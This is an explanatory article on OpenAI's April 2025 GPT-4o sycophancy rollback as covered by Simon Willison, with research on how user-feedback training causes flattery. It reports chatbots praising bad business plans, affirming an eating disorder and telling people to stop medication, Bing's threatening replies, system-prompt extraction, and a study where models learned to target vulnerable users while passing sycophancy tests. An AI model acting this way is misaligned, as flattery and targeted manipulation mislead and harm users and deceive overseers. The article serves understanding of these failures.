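# Simon Willison on GPT-4o's sycophancy and changes in model personality

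## How ChatGPT's personality was set, and what users were told before April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and praise bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, through flattery or agreement, at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Sycophancy is one trait of what developers call a model's personality, the tone, manners and dispositions it shows across conversations.

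Simon Willison covered the episode as it happened. His *About me* page describes him as an independent open source developer who has blogged since 2002. He co-created the web framework Django and coined the term "prompt injection" for a class of attacks on systems built on language models. Much of his blog consists of links with a short comment and generous quotation. *My approach to running a link blog* (Willison, 2024) dates this habit to November 2003. He also posts quotations without commentary and longer articles. AI companies often give him early access to products, and the one payment he discloses from them is from OpenAI, for his time at a preview of GPT-5.

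### Post-training and the system prompt

A company shapes a chatbot's manner partly by training the model and partly by giving it written instructions. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) explains that a model with only this training tends to continue a user's instructions instead of following them. Post-training turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's description, which Willison includes in his collection *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, staff first train the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then have the model answer prompts, score each answer with what OpenAI calls reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

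Many of those scores go back to human taste. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their picks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, give the arithmetic. The preference model assigns each answer a score *s*, and the difference between two scores passes through the logistic function:

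P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 88%. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well. If the people comparing answers tended to prefer agreeable ones, the assistant can learn the same preference even if no one wrote it down.

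A system prompt is text that an AI company places before each conversation and that users normally do not see. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *System prompts* that it uses this text to supply current information, such as its product names, and to encourage certain behaviours. In October 2024 Willison got ChatGPT to print its system prompt and saved the result on GitHub under his username, simonw (2024). The prompt opened with the model's name, a knowledge cutoff and the date, followed by the line "Personality: v2", with no explanation beside it.

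Someone at the company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and anyone who gets the old and new texts can compare them line by line. A training change takes longer and alters a mass of numbers. Bowman wrote in 2023 that models had hundreds of billions of internal connections and that no technique could satisfactorily show the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind a given output. Researchers have made some progress since then. In May 2024 Willison linked to Anthropic research that had isolated millions of interpretable features inside one of the company's models, including one for sycophantic praise. But Anthropic had full access to its own model, while a ChatGPT user who suspected that the training had changed could examine only the replies.

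The two methods are not entirely distinct, since a company can also train a model on a written statement of the character it wants. Anthropic later did this with a document that, as Willison noted in *ai-personality*, was not part of Claude's system prompt.

### Where the term "sycophancy" came from

On 5 April 2023 Willison (2023) posted, without comment, a passage from a survey by Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic. Bowman argued that more capable models can better recognise the circumstances of their training, and are therefore more likely to behave as expected in those circumstances and unexpectedly in others. This can take the form of sycophancy, in which a model answers subjective questions "in a way that flatters their user's stated beliefs", or sandbagging, in which a model endorses common misconceptions more readily when the user appears less educated. The passage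 comes from a chapter in which Bowman argued that developers have no reliable technique for steering language models.

Bowman credited both terms to a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they generated tests of model behaviour automatically and found that larger models more often repeated back the answer a user preferred. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the word "sycophancy" in this field further back, to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, who described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, or satisfies the letter of your instructions, regardless of the later consequences.

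Perez and colleagues had mostly tested models with multiple-choice questions in which users stated their opinions. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants then in use, including GPT-4, in open-ended conversation. When they asked for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, the comments were more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. When they challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell most for Meta's Llama 2, by up to 27%, and least for GPT-4.

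The same team looked for the cause in the comparisons people make between answers during training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But training harder against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, so human approval cannot be the whole explanation.

Pretraining seems to supply part of the rest. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from five families, at successive stages of training. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a planted claim about the answer, and measured how far the claim shifted the model's probabilities. Every model deferred to such claims straight after pretraining, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency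 to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent after pretraining but present in every post-trained model. These were small models of seven or eight billion parameters, answering with single letters, so the finding may not carry over to GPT-4o. If it does, chatbots learn to give way in conversation during post-training.

Neither experiment quite covers praise. A model can call a poor business plan brilliant without getting any fact wrong, and without the user having stated a belief for it to echo. Later researchers widened the term to include such cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a benchmark that defines social sycophancy as excessive validation of a user's desired self-image. Willison's own description of the tag, "When AI models only tell you what you want to hear," is broad enough to cover both praise and the behavior in the experiments.

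### Willison on Bing Chat and ChatGPT's memory

Willison's best-known early post on a chatbot's manner was about a disagreeable one. In February 2023 Microsoft gave people on a waiting list access to a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) collected the strangest conversations. In one, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and concluded, "You have not been a good user." In another, it told a student who had published its instructions that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Willison (2023) reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that the post drew more than a million visitors within days.

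Those instructions were the system prompt, a long list of rules for a character codenamed Sydney. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human judgements of its answers, and ChatGPT had produced nothing so odd in more than two months of public use. Because the Sydney rules existed, Willison thought Microsoft might have skipped that training and relied on a written description of how the bot should behave. He wondered whether a single rule, that responses should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", had caused the weirdness.

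Willison offered this as a guess, and he had little evidence for it. A detailed system prompt does not show that training was missing, because a company can use both. Bowman, writing two months later, thought problems such as sycophancy and sandbagging had probably played some role. Microsoft's fix did not settle the question either. By 17 February it had limited conversations to five exchanges and users to 50 messages a day, and the chatbot declined to discuss itself. In April 2025, Willison again read a cause into one line of a leaked prompt.

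*ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (Willison, October 2024) dealt with flattery directly. People were asking ChatGPT to tell them one thing about themselves that they might not know, and were sharing the answers as deep insights. Willison tried the question on his own account, where ChatGPT's memory feature held only a handful of notes: he programmed in Python on a Mac, spoke in public, and had some open source projects. ChatGPT replied that he had an inborn gift for building tools that were sturdy and "unexpectedly resourceful". Willison commented, "Such flattery!"

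Willison gave two reasons why ChatGPT had seemed to be studying him. The first was the Barnum effect, people's readiness to accept a vague description as an accurate portrait of themselves when they believe it was written for them. The second was ChatGPT's memory, which at that time was a short list of notes that the software pasted, out of sight, into the start of every new conversation. He could read the notes in the settings, and once he had, "the illusion instantly fell apart". Memory of this kind works much like a second system prompt that differs for each user, so two people could meet noticeably different manners in the same model on the same day.

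### Release notes, published prompts and model names

OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times in the year before April 2025. On 12 August 2024 it announced on X that a new version had been running since the previous week. Its *Model Release Notes* entry began with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", which OpenAI itself put in quotation marks. OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed but could not, because how to measure and communicate such changes was still a research problem. In Digital Trends' *There’s something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT*, Andrew Tarantola described a popular theory among users that OpenAI had added a new method of step-by-step reasoning. A company spokesperson denied this.

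OpenAI said it preferred the new version because experiments and feedback showed that users tended to like it better. Sharma and colleagues had found that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers, so this does little to rule out sycophancy. It also isn't evidence that the August version flattered anyone.

Two weeks later, on 26 August, Anthropic published the system prompts for three Claude models. Companies usually treated such prompts as trade secrets, and OpenAI had not disclosed its own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce*. In a post that appears in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior*, Anthropic employee Alex Albert promised a log of future changes to the prompts. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, called the publication "a much appreciated extension" of the openness Anthropic's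 Amanda Askell had shown in March, when she publicly explained an earlier Claude prompt.

Willison valued the prompts as documentation that companies had never thought to write. He pointed to an instruction that Claude should avoid filler such as "Certainly!" and "Of course!", which he took as a hint of an annoying habit that Anthropic was trying to correct. A prompt can indirectly reveal something about training, since a company has little reason to forbid a word that the model doesn't overuse. Willison also noted that the prompts applied only to Anthropic's own apps, and that developers who built on Claude through its programming interface (API) got the model without them.

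Developers using OpenAI's models could choose a dated version or an alias. A dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one fixed model, while an alias is a name that OpenAI can point at a different model at any time. In February, Willison (2025) explained in *LLM 0.22, the annotated release notes* that developers could "pin" their software to a dated version, and that OpenAI staff had confirmed they did not alter a model without changing its dated name. The exception was chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. It cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, twice the price of ordinary GPT-4o. It could change without warning and, as far as Willison could see, had no release notes, so a product built on it might behave differently a week after the company had tested it.

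On 27 March 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind the alias again and announced it in a post on X with four bullet points, the last of which was "Fewer emojis". Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, found it frustrating that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet" when the new version had just taken second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard. He called the alias "risky to build software against" and was glad that OpenAI planned to bring the improvements to a dated version. He wrote that the news belonged in OpenAI's changelog for developers, where the latest entry was a week old. OpenAI eventually adopted this practice, using the changelog in October 2026 to record an update to chat-latest, a later alias of the same kind.

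His complaint about the single tweet needs some qualification. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a help page for ChatGPT users separate from the developers' changelog, now has an entry for 27 March that is much more detailed than the post on X, although the page does not show when OpenAI added it. The page also has earlier entries on GPT-4o, some of which mention the model's manner.

| Date of entry | What OpenAI wrote about how GPT-4o responds |
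|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | Users tend to prefer it; no account of how the responses differ |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory; nothing on tone |
| 20 November 2024 | Writing that is more natural and "audience-aware" |
| 29 January 2025 | "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage" |
| 27 March 2025 | More intuitive and collaborative, slightly more concise, fewer emojis |

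The list may be missing a February update. Willison wrote on 17 February 2025 that the alias had been upgraded the week before, but the page has no GPT-4o entry for that month. The January version may have reached the API late, since he found the model "very chatty and keen on using emoji". In the March entry, OpenAI listed the changes in tone and understanding under the heading "'Fuzzy' improvements" and reported them as impressions of early testers. It gave no measurement, in that entry or any earlier one, of how often the model agreed with users or praised them.

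## The April 2025 update and Willison's comparison of system prompts

Some users found GPT-4o too flattering even before the update that OpenAI withdrew. On 22 April, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported complaints that the 27 March version fawned on people. According to *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (Romero, 2025), such complaints spread over about ten days and rose steeply after the next update.

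### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its 2 May post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In its 25 April release note, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was now better at choosing when to save memories and at solving scientific and mathematical problems. The company had also made "subtle changes to the way it responds" so that the model was more proactive and guided conversations "toward productive outcomes". The note did not mention praise or agreement.

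Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update improved "both intelligence and personality", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), but he conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that he first acknowledged the problem on 25 April, the day the rollout finished, when an X user complained that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately".

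On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised some fixes that day and others during the week. Willison (2025) posted the quotation on his blog on 28 April. Altman was referring to at least one update before that of 25 April, but OpenAI later explained only the April update.

OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late Sunday night. On Monday it began replacing the model with the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI, by its own account, wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the older model first, overnight, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would get it later that day.

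OpenAI did not name the version it restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which would mean that OpenAI had also undone its January and March updates. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's phrase "the previous GPT‑4o version", which suggests the March version.

### Two examples of the behaviour

Willison's favourite example came from Reddit. A user had asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift, and reported that the model had called the idea genius and advised investing $30,000 in it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the reply at length. ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and credited the user with thinking through production, safety and marketing with "incredible instinct". The user was joking, but someone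 with a mediocre plan and real savings could have received the same kind of answer.

Another user pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT supplied some, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The model failed by going along with a request that described symptoms of illness.

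Both users were trying the model out, and people tend to share the most extreme answers they get. The screenshots show that the updated model could respond this way, but not how often it did or whether the March version would have done the same. Willison worried about people who took such answers seriously. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that the chatbot was like "a digital yes-man available 24/7", and that people might make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

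### The old prompt and its replacement

On Monday Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced that the company had released its first fix the night before. He wrote that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". A system message is the same as a system prompt. OpenAI did not publish the faulty prompt or the new one.

In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the change. He had asked whether anyone had saved them, and learned that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous user known for extracting system prompts, had. Willison put both versions on GitHub and published a diff, which marks the lines removed and added. He published the post at 2:31 am on 29 April, while the rollback was still under way and before OpenAI had published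 an explanation.

OpenAI removed instructions for the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference as a conversation went on, to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", and to converse naturally and show "genuine curiosity". It replaced them with instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

The old passage is mostly about manner and contains no instruction to praise anyone or agree with a false statement. But a model that copies a user's excitement about a new business plan may well call the plan exciting, and "preference" could cover opinions as well as style. The new passage explicitly forbids flattery, which might reduce it whatever its cause.

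Willison introduced the old text as "The system prompt that caused the sycophancy" and joked that everything in AI "always comes down to vibes". He had better grounds for blaming the prompt than for his guess about Bing in 2023, since an OpenAI employee had just blamed a system message. Romero looked at the same changes that day but saw no intention to flatter in the old wording and suspected an obscure combination of factors. Other writers repeated the prompt explanation with qualifications. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* credited Willison, among others, with showing the change that "may have caused this". Goldman quoted both passages and added that the problem probably had deeper causes than a few words.

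These accounts all come from Pliny's copies, so they do not corroborate one another on the wording. McLaughlin had confirmed only that OpenAI changed the prompt. Willison ended his post by wishing that OpenAI would publish its system prompts, as Anthropic did, "so tricks like this weren't necessary".

### OpenAI's first statement

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April. It wrote that it had meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model tended to give answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

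A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer shortly after reading it. A person who is told that their business idea is genius may click it immediately and discover the idea's faults months later, when the answer is no longer on the screen to rate. The explanation also fits what Sharma and colleagues found about human preferences.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test updates before release. It would also offer a choice of default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. It also planned to refine "core training techniques and system prompts" to steer the model away from sycophancy. It did not mention system prompts again, and it left out its edit to the system prompt two days earlier.

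Willison called OpenAI's post "relatively thin". He did not list what was missing, but OpenAI had not explained how it tested the update or why nobody had stopped it. He found it more notable that the post "exists on the OpenAI news site at all", and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. Five days earlier, the company had described the personality change in a few sentences on a help page.

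In the same post, Willison wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing "Try to match the user's vibe" from the system prompt was part of the fix, "but in the absence of a denial I've decided to believe that's what happened". This was a narrower claim than the one he had made the day before, because a company can change an instruction as part of a fix even if that instruction did not cause the fault. OpenAI's silence was weak evidence either way, since its statement did not discuss the contents of any prompt.

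### Willison's correction

Willison later added an update to his 29 April post, leaving the original sentence in place above it. He wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe "wasn't the cause of the bug". He added that the edit had been "a temporary workaround" during the rollback, and that other observers had reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

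The best evidence for the correction is that the phrase predates the faulty update. A copy of ChatGPT's prompt dated 27 March, four weeks before the update, already contains it in a passage that differs from the removed one by only a few words. OpenAI also gave almost the same instruction to two other models, o3 and o4-mini, in a prompt dated 16 April. The instruction therefore cannot by itself explain why GPT-4o's answers became so much worse after 24 April.

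The oldest of these copies has the same date as the March update, and Crouse was reporting complaints about that version before OpenAI released the next one, so the phrase may still have contributed to the milder flattery of those weeks. The April model may also have responded more strongly to the same words.

When Willison wrote "confirmed", he went further than OpenAI's post of 2 May, the most likely basis for his correction. OpenAI wrote that it had changed the system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", and attributed the sycophancy to several training changes that may have combined badly. It did not mention the phrase. Willison (2025) accordingly described the prompt change as a temporary fix in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the same day.

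OpenAI also did not address McLaughlin's remark, which is still the best reason to think the prompt played some part. McLaughlin may have meant that OpenAI had changed another part of the prompt for the April launch, or that an existing prompt had unexpected effects on the new model. In either case, training could still be the main cause.

The word "temporary" also needs qualifying, because a copy of the prompt dated 3 May, after the rollback, still has the instruction against flattery. OpenAI may have had good reason to keep it if the model it restored was the March version, which users had already complained about.

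Over these weeks ChatGPT's users met both versions of the model under both passages:

| Period in 2025 | Model | Passage in the prompt | Reports of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March to 24 April | Earlier version | Match the user's vibe | Some complaints of fawning |
| 24 to 27 April | April update | Match the user's vibe | Complaints rose steeply |
| 28 to 29 April | April update, during the rollback | Avoid flattery | An "antidote", according to McLaughlin |
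| After the rollback | Earlier version | Avoid flattery | "More balanced", according to OpenAI |

Complaints rose when the model changed and the prompt's passage about the user's vibe stayed the same, which suggests that training caused the flattery. OpenAI then edited the prompt on Sunday while the April model was still running. Even if answers improved that night, that would not show that the old passage had caused the flattery, because OpenAI removed one instruction and added another at the same time. OpenAI released no figures for how often the model flattered users in any of the four periods.

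If the copies are accurate, a diff of two prompts shows which words a company changed, and the new words often reveal which fault it was trying to correct. The diff doesn't show what effect a given sentence had, or whether the company also changed the model. As Lambert (2025) stressed in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, OpenAI's April update was a new set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the system prompt was only part of what changed.

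Several people who had worked on chatbots doubted that a prompt could do much about trained behaviour. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive who had led Bing, argued that once a company has trained a model to be sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights and no one can simply switch it off. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said on Reddit within hours of the rollback that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to make a model reliably do something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, according to a summary by VentureBeat (2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it only to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious".

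Willison compared only the texts of the system prompts. A direct test would have given the same questions to the March and April models, each with the old passage, with the new one and with neither. The Decoder reported on 26 April that chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, so for a few days outsiders could have run part of this test through it with their own system prompts.

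Lambert would rather have a company's model spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, than its system prompt. He quoted Anthropic's Amanda Askell, who explained that developers write tests first and then look for a prompt that passes them. On this view, the prompt is whatever wording passed the tests, and a spec gives readers a better idea of what the company was testing for. OpenAI's existing spec told the model not to be sycophantic, so readers could tell that the April model had departed from the company's stated aims. They needed an account of the training and testing to learn why.

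## OpenAI's second explanation and what Willison took from it

OpenAI supplied much of that account in a second, much longer post on 2 May 2025. It described how it builds an update to GPT-4o, what it had changed in April and why its reviewers had allowed the release. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" and gave no measurements.

### How several good changes could produce a bad model

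OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it often tests many small training adjustments separately, combines them in a single model with fresh post-training, and then evaluates that model for launch. Adjustments that work well alone may therefore not be tested together until late in the process.

The reward signals used in post-training cover different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, so an answer that does poorly on one can make up for it on another. In April it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and made other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal,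 which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also believed the clicks had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, 1 − *w*, the totals are:

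candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 0.375, and above that the flattering answer wins.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Suppose that one change gives approval a weight of 0.3, and another, made for a different reason, adds 0.1 to a signal that scores answers the same way. The candid answer still scores highest with either change alone, but not with both.

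Even a lead of 0.02 can have a large effect if the company trains hard enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of this training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and then rescales the results, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. In the invented example, a lead of 0.02 multiplies the odds of flattery over candor by about 1.2 when β is 10, and by about 7.4 when β is 100.

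### Why the reviewers let it through

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, in what the company calls vibe checks. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns.

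The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that praised well-meaning users' bad plans.

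The A/B test also looked good, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then judged it partly by those clicks. Users may also have preferred it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that participants rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust than a non-sycophantic one, and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the personal conflict they had asked about, which ratings of the answers would not show.

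The only warning came from the vibe checks, in which some testers thought that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though its measurements were favorable. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

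The post ended with a set of promised changes:

| Problem in April | Promised remedy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI reviewed behavior less formally than safety | Let problems of personality, reliability, deception or hallucination block a launch, even on qualitative evidence |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | Add such tests, improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check adherence to the model spec more closely |
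| Good metrics outweighed testers' unease | Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision |
| Only a small A/B test reached users before launch | In some cases, add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback |
| The release note said too little, and OpenAI made no announcement | Announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations |

The first promise is the hardest to keep, because it would sometimes require OpenAI to withhold a model that users like. OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubts would have to be to block a release.

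### Willison's reading

Willison had found OpenAI's first post thin, but he was "delighted" with the second. It reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", the report in which engineers explain why a service failed and how they will prevent it from happening again. This one covered "an AI personality bug". The post has a postmortem's timeline and list of remedies, but its diagnosis is less complete. After an outage, engineers can often reproduce the fault and show which change triggers it, whereas OpenAI reported no such test.

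Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to influence the model in this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI had not said it was the first time. Its first statement described training on such clicks as normal practice, and on 2 May it called the April signal "additional". OpenAI may have used the clicks earlier in another form, for instance to select training examples, and made them a separate reward only in April.

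Willison thought the "biggest miss" was that OpenAI let its automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks". OpenAI's account supports him, although the testers' warning was less clear than his criticism suggests. Someone who reads that a model feels slightly off in tone might reasonably expect it to be irritating, not to endorse dangerous plans.

Willison was also "very suspicious" of ChatGPT's memory, which by then could draw on earlier conversations as well as saved notes. OpenAI wrote that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Willison accurately reported memory as a possible contributor.

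Later experiments support his suspicion more than OpenAI did. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how five models gave personal advice with and without information from those conversations. A memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

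In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Across 14 models, the rate at which a model validated something it should have questioned rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match with the user, not just to the extra text. Neither team tested the April version of GPT-4o or ChatGPT's own memory system.

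"Most significantly", Willison wrote, it looked as though users were "finally going to get release notes". ChatGPT already had release notes, but OpenAI admitted they had contained too little information. Willison still had good reason to be pleased, because OpenAI was now promising to explain an update's problems as well as its improvements.

In June, Willison told the story again in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, his keynote at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco. He called it "the best bug" of the year, but said that ChatGPT had also been advising people to stop taking their medication, which was "a genuine problem". He gave OpenAI credit for the rollback and for its "fascinating" explanation. When he showed the two system prompts, he said the new one was only a patch and joked, "The cure to sycophancy is you tell the bot, don't be sycophantic."

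In the talk, Willison objected to memory because it took away his control over what went into a prompt, not because of flattery. He had asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume in a photograph, and it had added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", apparently because of something in his earlier conversations. He said he had turned memory off.

### A small change for 500 million people

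OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle". But with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a fault that affects one in 10,000 of them reaches 50,000 people.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides measured rates for a different chatbot, Claude. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They judged that 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the model validated what the user already believed. The researchers estimated that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. A company that tested 10,000 conversations would expect to find about eight, so the rate could double in a small A/B test without anyone noticing.

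The April fault was probably much more common than that, since complaints rose within days. Feedback from the whole user base quickly showed OpenAI what a small trial had missed. Releasing the update to a gradually growing share of users might have revealed the problem while exposing fewer people to it.

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It said people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier, and that it would make this use a larger part of its safety work. Willison read this as OpenAI acknowledging that such systems had to take on much more responsibility.

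### Does training on user approval produce sycophancy?

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's new signal comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people could leave on the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They trained a model to predict which answers would get one, and added its prediction as a reward alongside those for helpfulness and safety. They then gave users three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how they used this reward. Each version received at least a million prompts.

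| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more positive and "bubbly". The model also learned to say goodbye too often, because users tended to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. If Meta had judged the versions by hearts alone, it would have picked the least helpful one. These changes fit OpenAI's account of how a feedback signal can shift a model's personality while its A/B test results improve. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model praised bad ideas or accepted false claims.

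*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper on training chatbots in production, found that models that predict thumbs-up clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and the researchers compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. They kept the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

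Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had found much worse behavior about five months before the April update. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs ratings from simulated users. Some of these users rewarded encouragement of drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to give it. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognize those users and behaved normally with everyone else. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) later reproduced this kind of targeting.

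The simulated users were extreme by design, and the researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it from how real people behave. The result still matters for OpenAI's promise to add sycophancy tests, because the harmful models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than they had before training. When only 2% of users rewarded the behavior, the difference in scores disappeared. Mixing safety data into the training improved the test scores but removed little of the harm.

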